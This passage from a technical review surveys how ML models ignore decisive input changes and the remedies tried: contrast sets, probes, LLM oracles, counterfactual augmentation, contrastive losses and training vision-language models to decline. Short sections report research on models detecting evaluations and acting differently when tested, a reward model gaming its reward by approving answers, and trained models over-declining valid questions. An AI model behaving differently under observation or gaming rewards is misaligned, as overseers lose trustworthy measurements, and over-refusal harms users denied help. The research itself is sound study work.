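Encoders may use different ranges of scores, so it helps to divide the gap (how far a contradiction lowers the score) by the invariance error (the average effect of a paraphrase). The result is about five or six in OpenCLIP and EVA02-CLIP, three in CLIP, and only 0.2 in SigLIP2. Wrong numbers were the hardest errors to detect. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the true caption higher 95% of the time when the false one had the wrong object, 83% when it had the wrong colour and 66% when it had the wrong number. This fits the trouble that larger models have with counting in altered pictures.

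The two SigLIP base models aren't excessively invariant in the strict sense, because their scores change a lot, but the changes don't match the changes in meaning. Lee suggests that the training objective is responsible, since CLIP learns to rank captions against each other while SigLIP scores each pair separately. But the results are suspicious and could come from a fault in how the test fed captions to these models. SigLIP is good at naming objects in pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a positive rate of 47% for swapped objects. SigLIP2 preferred the true caption to the most drastic contradictions only 12% of the time, far below chance. Someone should rule out such a fault before blaming the objective.

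The swaps also come from short word lists (11 objects, 11 colours and 5 numbers), and Lee leaves human checking for later work. Some swaps may be faulty, because an "orange" in a caption may be a fruit, and a photograph of a dog may also contain a cat.

### Reading the model's activations

The counting tests only partly settled whether models that give the usual count lack information about the right one or have it but don't use it. Probes test this more directly. If a probe can predict the right count from a model's activations on new examples, the information is present.

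*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied probes to every layer of two Qwen models, using altered pictures for which the right answer was a number from 1 to 9. When the model wrongly gave the usual count, a probe at some intermediate layer still assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out examples. Later layers increasingly favoured the usual count. This suggests that in roughly half or more of these errors, the right number was present at an intermediate layer but was lost before the model answered. The other cases are unclear, because a probe can fail to detect information that is present in a different form.

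Similar gaps appear in other visual tasks. In *CueClash* (2026), a probe on the visual features entering the language model explained 86% of the variation in depth, and the activations held far more depth information than the depth maps the model drew. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes on a Qwen model identified the letter of the right answer with up to 91.3% accuracy just before the model answered, but this didn't guarantee that the model would choose it. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes were better at identifying which items belonged to a puzzle's solution than at predicting whether the model would solve it.

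*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, using models that judged whether a proposed answer was correct. Pushing the activations in the direction their probe had learned made the models favour "correct" over "incorrect", while pushing them in random directions had essentially no effect.

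Their results also show how a probe can miss information that a model's activations still contain. A probe that they fitted to the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.) When the question asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 after they removed the directions in which activations vary with the form of the reply. The models' own verdicts reached only 0.665 on the reversed question, which means that much of that failure was in expressing a judgement rather than forming one. All these models had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

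A probe can also read the wrong feature and still be perfectly accurate. *Decodability Is Not Validity* gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, let N be the same for the food, and compare two probes:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, reviews that praise the service score at least 1 and all others at most 0.5, so both probes separate the two groups perfectly. But only s₂ changes when someone rewrites the part about the food. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, probes were trained on reviews whose opinions of food and service usually agreed. Changing only the opinion of the food then shifted the "service" score by 54–83% of the distance between the two groups, even among probes about as accurate as the best one. A probe therefore needs its own two-sided test. Training on reviews where the two opinions varied independently removed most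 of the systematic shift.

### Searching without a hypothesis

Contrast sets and probes both start from a guess about which feature a model might ignore. Lee chose objects, colours and numbers, and so would have missed a model that ignored "left" and "right". Metamers and level-set search don't need such a guess, but they require access to the model's internals and don't show how often a blind spot matters. The search for name swaps in reading comprehension falls in between, because Welbl and colleagues chose the type of edit but left the choice of name to an algorithm.

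Selecting examples because a model fails on them also distorts the error rate. In Tang and colleagues' 2020 Chinese reading test, experts wrote questions that shared many words with a misleading part of the passage, and the researchers kept a question only if it fooled a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa. BERT, which was not used in the selection, gave the exact answer to 16.8% of these questions, compared with 67.7% on the ordinary test. The traps therefore work on BERT too, but we can learn little from its low score about how often such traps occur in real questions. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues advise against letting a model's mistakes guide the editing. A tester can still use a search to find an unexpected blind spot, then write new edits of the feature involved without consulting the model and measure the error rate on those edits.

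### Edits that miss their target

Deciding whether an edit is valid can be harder than making it. In the study of scientific claims, three people independently labelled all 478 edited items without knowing which sentence had been edited. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 decisive edits. Edits that restated a single observation as a general rule did worst, with only 58% confirmed. The rest failed mostly because the labellers agreed that the edit hadn't made the claim broader.

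The neutral edits did worse, with 96 of 190 surviving. Some were supposed to add only length, but the model that wrote them used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46, most readers thought the original claim had changed. Revising the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases cut the rate to 10.9%.

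The readers still disagreed about explanatory additions. One thought that naming a thing more precisely changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions hadn't settled the question, so neither view was a mistake. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that changed length. As a result, the judges' 94.5% for neutral edits doesn't cover changes in length, one of the best-known things that sway them.

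The share of usable edits depends heavily on what is edited. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, two AI judges both accepted 93% of edits that swapped a person's gender in a biography, 58% of edits that added or removed a negation in a product review, and 13–29% of automatic swaps of religious or sexual identity in online comments. Even among the accepted negation edits, two other AI readers thought 12–22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the sentence.

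### Oracles with the same blind spot

Using a language model to confirm edits saves money, but that model may miss the same changes as the model under test. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of which is supposed to be better. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. In 19 pairs, no more than half of the people chose the sentence the benchmark labelled as better.

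Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna were asked to choose the better sentence in each pair. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of the pairs, about as often as a panel of five people (93.4%), but caught only 9–20% of the pairs with a doubtful label, while a single person caught 47%. High agreement means little here, because a checker that approved every label would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and catch no doubtful labels. The catch rates are rough because only 19 pairs had doubtful labels. The difference was smaller in a Quebec French set with 112 such pairs, where the models caught 38–46% and a single person caught 50%.

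The pairs that a model wrongly rejects are a bigger problem. Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings as a filter and tested ten small open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. The open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs Gemini rejected than on those it accepted. Removing every rejected pair raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The filter had removed many of the cases that people get right and models get wrong. The researchers repeated the test with Dutch sentences, having fixed the whole procedure in advance, and found a gap of 13.4 points between accepted and rejected pairs.

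If the oracle that supplies the right answers overlooks a decisive edit, it reports that the right answer is unchanged, and the tester discards an edit that would have exposed the tested model's blind spot. If the oracle also grades the answers, it may accept the old one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

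Adding more judges helps less when they share blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of ten judges who favour one answer by eight votes to two. Three of the eight share a blind spot, so their votes provide less evidence than three independent votes would. The study also found that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write the edits, check them and act as judges, but still had people decide which answer was right.

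### Models that recognise a test

A model may also read more carefully when its input looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks them.

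The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which open reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and another in which thoughts about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. Neither study measured excessive invariance. If models are more careful when they recognise a test, a two-sided test will understate how often they miss decisive changes in ordinary use.

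An odd edit can also make the altered version look more like a test than the original, so the model treats the two differently for the wrong reason. Testers can reduce this risk by starting from real users' questions and making edits that a user might have written. They could also use Li and colleagues' method, showing a model each version separately and checking that it finds both equally test-like.

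## What makes a model respond to features it ignored?

Ordinary training doesn't push a model to use a decisive feature when an easier clue already predicts the label. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the training data, the loss, or both. Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss by penalizing leftover clues, and Welbl and colleagues changed the data by using altered questions. Most later remedies also rely on edited inputs, and a model trained on them often learns to respond to those particular edits and little else.

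### Adding edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that a positive review became negative or the reverse, making only the changes needed. If most reviews of horror films are negative, a classifier can treat the word "horror" as a sign of dislike. Once every review has a near-copy with the opposite label, "horror" appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts the label.

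The table shows the accuracy of a Bi-LSTM, a type of network that was common before BERT.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained only on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. The combined training set was twice as large, which may explain the small gain on original reviews but hardly explains the large gain on edited ones. BERT did better than the network on edited reviews. But on SNLI, where a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, editing the first sentence lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Editing a review took about five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

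The edited test reviews came from the same editors as the training reviews, so these results don't show whether the network would respond to other kinds of edit. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that it may not. In one example, "The two children near the lady are eating something" becomes false when "eating" changes to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, like "horror" in the film reviews, so a simple classifier learns to ignore it and will miss a change from "two" to "three".

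They also analyse a linear model in which the genuine and misleading features are equally strong. Let a be the share of the genuine signal that the edits cover. Compared with an ideal model that uses all the genuine features and nothing else, the average squared error works out as

without edited examples: 1/6
with edited examples: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If the edits cover everything (a = 1), the error disappears. If they cover a fifth of the signal, it is 0.33, twice what it would have been without them. (The paper puts the break-even point at about a = 0.77, but its definitions give 0.5.)

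Joshi and He tested this on real text by training RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples at a time and measuring its accuracy on different kinds of edits.

| Training examples | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of training helped with its own kind of edit and hurt performance on the others. Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, where training on pairs with replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. This may be because most of the BoolQ training examples were still ordinary, which could have kept the unedited features useful.

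### Edits written by language models

Recent work often replaces paid editors with language models. *iFlip* (2026) has a model revise its edits after feedback. This raised the rate of successful label changes by an average of 98.4% over methods that make one attempt, but took much longer to run. Checking the edits also helps. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained classifiers to judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Accuracy on counterfactual pairs rose from 62.8% to 68.7% with unchecked edits and to 74.6% with checked ones. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 87.2% to 88.4%.

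Training on even a small amount of edited data can greatly improve a model's accuracy on a contrast set, but the gain can depend on which test set is used. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, reports that ELECTRA-small, an early language model, scored nearly 90% on SNLI but 75% on a contrast set. Training on a small number of similar edits raised the contrast-set score to nearly 90%. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), training on model-written edits lowered the error rate, averaged over six kinds of label change, from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original contrast set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one.

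The same problem appears in models that match pictures with captions. Developers often train them on "hard negatives", captions that a small edit has made false. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared CLIP with NegCLIP, a version trained this way. On one benchmark of small caption changes, NegCLIP scored 83.6 and CLIP scored 73.0, but on another NegCLIP scored only 1.8 and CLIP 1.4.

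In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) found a more basic fault in the training of models that answer questions about pictures. The original method computed its loss mostly on the placeholders that mark where the image goes, and it made both LLaVA models in the study worse. With a corrected loss, accuracy on a separate test of spatial relations rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6.0 for Idefics2.

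All of these are small or older models. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), few researchers have used counterfactual pairs to fine-tune large language models, so it is unclear how well the method works on current ones.

### Pulling neutral edits together and pushing decisive ones apart

Training on labelled pairs tells a model what to answer, but not how similar its internal representations of the two inputs should be. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, added a loss that controls this directly. For each input x, they made a neutral edit x_f by swapping in synonyms and a decisive edit x_o by replacing one word with its antonym. With d as the distance between two representations, their pairwise loss adds the following to ordinary cross-entropy:

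α·d(x, x_f) + β·max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

The first term pulls the neutral edit towards the original, and the second pushes the decisive edit away until it is at least a margin m from the original. For BERT, the best settings were α = 1, β = 1.2 and m = 1.

Suppose the neutral edit starts at a distance of 0.4 and the decisive edit at 0.1. The added loss is 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.48. If training moves the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. A model that ignores every edit has both distances at 0 and a loss of 1.2, while one that treats every edit as a major change has both at 1 and a loss of 1.0. Both losses are well above 0.34, and neither model would pass a two-sided test.

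A second version, the triplet loss, compares the two distances with each other:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

The table gives results for BERT on MNLI, a larger dataset of the same kind as SNLI. The last two columns show how often an attacker could fool the model by choosing which words to swap.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonyms changed the answer | An antonym left the answer unchanged |
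|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Synonyms only (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Both kinds (triplet loss) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training only on synonyms removed much of the oversensitivity but made the model more invariant to antonyms. The same happened with RoBERTa, whose antonym rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. This side effect depends on the training method. A2T, another way of training BERT against synonym swaps, left the antonym rate almost unchanged at 56.5%. Training on both synonym and antonym swaps lowered both rates but protected less against synonym swaps than SAFER did.

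Some of the antonym "failures" are probably correct answers. Chen and colleagues swapped in the antonyms automatically, and they acknowledge that an antonym in an unimportant part of a sentence may not change the right answer. They also trained and tested with the same kinds of swap, so a model could still ignore changes to numbers or names.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a contrastive loss to keep a model from relying only on the words edited to make a counterfactual pair. The two texts in a pair differ in just a few words, so cross-entropy mostly strengthens the weights for those words. The contrastive loss also compares each text with unrelated texts that have a different label. These differ from it in many ways, so the model has to use more of the text to separate them.

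With BERT, average accuracy on reviews from other sources was 85.4% after ordinary training, 86.3% with edited pairs and 87.7% with the added loss. With RoBERTa on sentence pairs, edited pairs alone lowered the average from 64.7% to 63.8%, but the added loss raised it to 66.8%. While accuracy on other sources improved, BERT's accuracy on SNLI, the original source, fell from 78.9% to 75.4%.

More varied edits also helped. T5, another early language model, averaged 64.5% on other sources when trained on 8,300 examples with four edits for each original, compared with 61.2% when trained on 20,000 unedited examples.

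### Training a model to decline

As the mirage tests showed, models often describe pictures that aren't there. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, argues that standard training barely discourages this. It compares the best possible model that uses the picture with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average losses is

I(A;V|Q),

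the information that the picture V provides about the answer A for someone who already knows the question Q. If the answer to a certain question is "yes" for 90% of pictures and the picture always settles it, the difference is 0.47 bits. At 99%, it is only 0.08 bits. More training data of the same kind doesn't make it any larger.

The paper measures how much a model's answers depend on the picture with a quantity called grounding:

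G = average of KL(p(answer | Q, V) ‖ p(answer | Q, V′))

(This G is unrelated to the G(x) in the definition of excessive invariance.) V and V′ are two pictures that could accompany the same question, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a model answers "yes" with 90% probability for one picture and 10% for the other, the divergence is about 2.5 bits, and if the probability is 90% for both, it is zero. G is zero exactly when the model's answers never depend on the picture, and such a model can still have a nearly perfect training loss.

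Ordinary training has a second gap. The training data contain no examples with missing or mismatched pictures, so the loss doesn't depend on how a model responds to them.

The remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connector between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with the right picture. In the second, the model sees each question with its own picture, with a blank one, with a wrong one from the same field, and with a wrong one from another field. It learns to answer when the picture is the right one and to decline otherwise.

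On 15 training runs covering ten open models, the share of blank or wrong pictures that produced a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. These are averages over four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Picture and mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank: answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field: answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field: answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
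| Right: declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model still often failed to notice a wrong picture of the right type, such as somebody else's chest X-ray. It also declined more questions it should have answered. In the most extreme run, InternVL3-8B produced mirages for only 2.9% of the blank and wrong pictures but declined to answer for 44.3% of the valid ones. Its accuracy on the valid pictures fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

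In a set of retraining experiments, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid pictures raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank pictures eliminated mirages on blank ones but left the rate at 91.6% on wrong ones. Training it on all four kinds of picture brought the overall rate down to 6.1%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures left the overall rate at 77.3%, so general practice at refusing isn't enough.

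The first stage is harder to justify. Training with the second stage alone achieved that 6.1%, about as low as both stages together in a comparable run (6.0%), and the model wrongly declined fewer questions. The paper's theorem about the first stage also applies to a different loss from the one the researchers used. When they trained with the theorem's loss, mirages stayed near their original level.

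Learning to decline doesn't necessarily teach a model to read pictures better. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after. The researchers didn't test altered pictures like the five-headed giraffe.

### Reward models that notice what changed

A reward model can also learn from edited answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality. Their method, Crome, trains the reward model to score the better version higher.

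Crome also needs pairs that deserve equal scores. Paraphrasing an answer might accidentally change its content, so the researchers instead attached two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the longer or more polished one shouldn't win. If Δ is the difference between the two scores (better minus worse in a ranked pair), the loss adds up

the usual log(1 + e^(−Δ)) for each ranked pair, and
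½[log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + log(1 + e^Δ)] for each tied pair.

Raising Δ from 0 to 2 lowers the loss on a ranked pair from 0.69 to 0.13 but raises it on a tied pair from 0.69 to 1.13. (The paper as printed has a minus sign before the tied pairs, which would reward large differences.)

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. Most of the gain came from safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%). Crome did slightly worse on some chat comparisons than RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Here too, training on decisive edits alone gave lower accuracy than including the tied pairs.

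Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on reWordBench, which rewords inputs without changing their meaning. That test measures oversensitivity, and RewardBench's four categories don't separate out factual errors. These results therefore don't show directly whether the reward model would score a response differently if a date in it were changed.

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge answers one sentence at a time. The model first checks whether a sentence agrees with the supporting documents, then reasons about whether it is true. These judgments can differ when, for example, a document says that *1984* was published in 1949 and an answer says it was *written* in 1949. The answer may seem to match, but George Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

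They tested the method on answers to questions from a Chinese search engine and measured its F1 score for false sentences. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of false sentences the model flags with the share of flagged sentences that are false.

| Training | F1 for false sentences |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 |
| A label for each sentence | 0.319 |
| Agreement with documents, reasoning, then truth | 0.338 |
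| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

Labelling individual sentences produced most of the improvement, but even the best score was low. When Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model got worse at finding errors. About 87% of the answers were labelled correct, so the model could usually get its reward by approving them. It improved only after they added a reward for catching false sentences and a penalty for missing them.

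### When curing one fault causes the other

Training against synonym swaps made BERT ignore more antonyms, and training on hard negatives can do the reverse. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added "hard positives", captions that an edit had changed but left true. For one picture of brown grass, the models gave these scores:

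| Caption | CLIP | Trained on false captions | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on false captions correctly lowered the score of "blue grass" below that of "brown grass", but it lowered the score of "chestnut grass", which was also true, even more. The model had apparently learned to treat edited captions as false. When a test required both true captions to outscore the false one, CLIP's performance fell by 12.9%, and that of models trained on hard negatives fell by up to 38.7%, while people still scored 99%. Some drop is automatic, because a model that guesses would pass the stricter test a third of the time instead of half.

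Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on both kinds of caption, which reduced the oversensitivity and kept most of the gains on false captions. But the benefit again stayed close to the edits CLIP was trained on. Training on reordered captions didn't help with replaced words, or the other way round.

Most of these studies rely on human judgment or word lists to decide whether an edit changes the right answer, which leaves some uncertainty. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, avoided it by using a task where they could prove whether the answer changes. A neural network receives a set of points joined by links, each with a different weight, and has to find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that keeps all the points connected. A link is left out of this tree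 exactly when it is the heaviest link on some loop.

Take two towns, A and B, joined by a road that costs 5. If a single road attaches a new pair of towns, C and D, to B, no loop forms and the road from A to B has to stay. Suppose instead that roads costing 1 join A to C and B to D, and a road costing 2 joins C to D. The four roads form a loop, and the road from A to B drops out because it is the most expensive. The first attachment is a neutral change and the second is decisive. Dong and Qin also used a decisive edit that only lowers the cost of an existing link.

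They trained a graph transformer (a transformer adapted to networks of points) to keep its answers after an attachment was joined to the original graph by a single link. The original graphs and the attachments each had 16 points. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training | Changed an answer after a single-link attachment | Responded to a decisive two-link attachment | Responded to a decisive cost change |
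|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Neutral attachments with correct labels | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| The same, with a strong penalty for changed predictions | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty alone | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |

Accuracy on unedited graphs was practically unchanged, so by that measure and the first column, the training was a success. It would have passed even a two-sided test if the decisive edits had been cost changes. The combined score for keeping the answer after neutral attachments and correctly updating it after cost changes rose from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%. The damage showed up only with the two-link attachments. Every attachment in training had been harmless, so the network could do well by becoming less sensitive to attachments in general.

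A tester should therefore include decisive edits that resemble the neutral edits used in training. The two kinds of decisive edit also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers selected them, so the experiment doesn't prove that the resemblance alone caused the difference in results.

Dong and Qin avoided this trade-off by running the ordinarily trained network separately on each block, a part of the graph that stays connected if any single point is removed. All the unwanted changes disappeared, and the network responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments. But this only works for problems that split into independent parts. A more general remedy would be to include decisive attachments in training, which they suggest but didn't test.

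The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where researchers tested it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Varied edits with reliable new labels | Reviews, sentence pairs and reading questions, mostly with small or older models | Paid editing or extra computing, and sometimes lower accuracy on features nobody edited |
| Contrastive training on synonyms and antonyms | Automatic edits of both kinds | BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of sentences | Weaker protection against synonyms than synonym-only training |
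| Contrastive training on counterfactual pairs | Edited pairs alongside unrelated examples | Four early language models on reviews and sentence pairs | Lower accuracy on some data from the original source |
| True and false edited captions | About 1.8 million captions | CLIP | A small part of the gain from false captions alone |
| Training to decline | Blank and wrong pictures for each question | Ten open vision-language models | More refusals on valid pictures, up to 44.3% in one run |
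| Causal training of reward models | A language model that can edit one quality at a time | Reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 | Slightly worse results on some chat comparisons |
| Sentence-by-sentence reward training | Human labels for agreement and truth, with reasons | Answers to Chinese search questions | Two stages of human labelling |
| Running a network on separate blocks | A problem that splits into independent parts | Spanning trees and shortest paths | Little or no accuracy, but it doesn't apply to most tasks |
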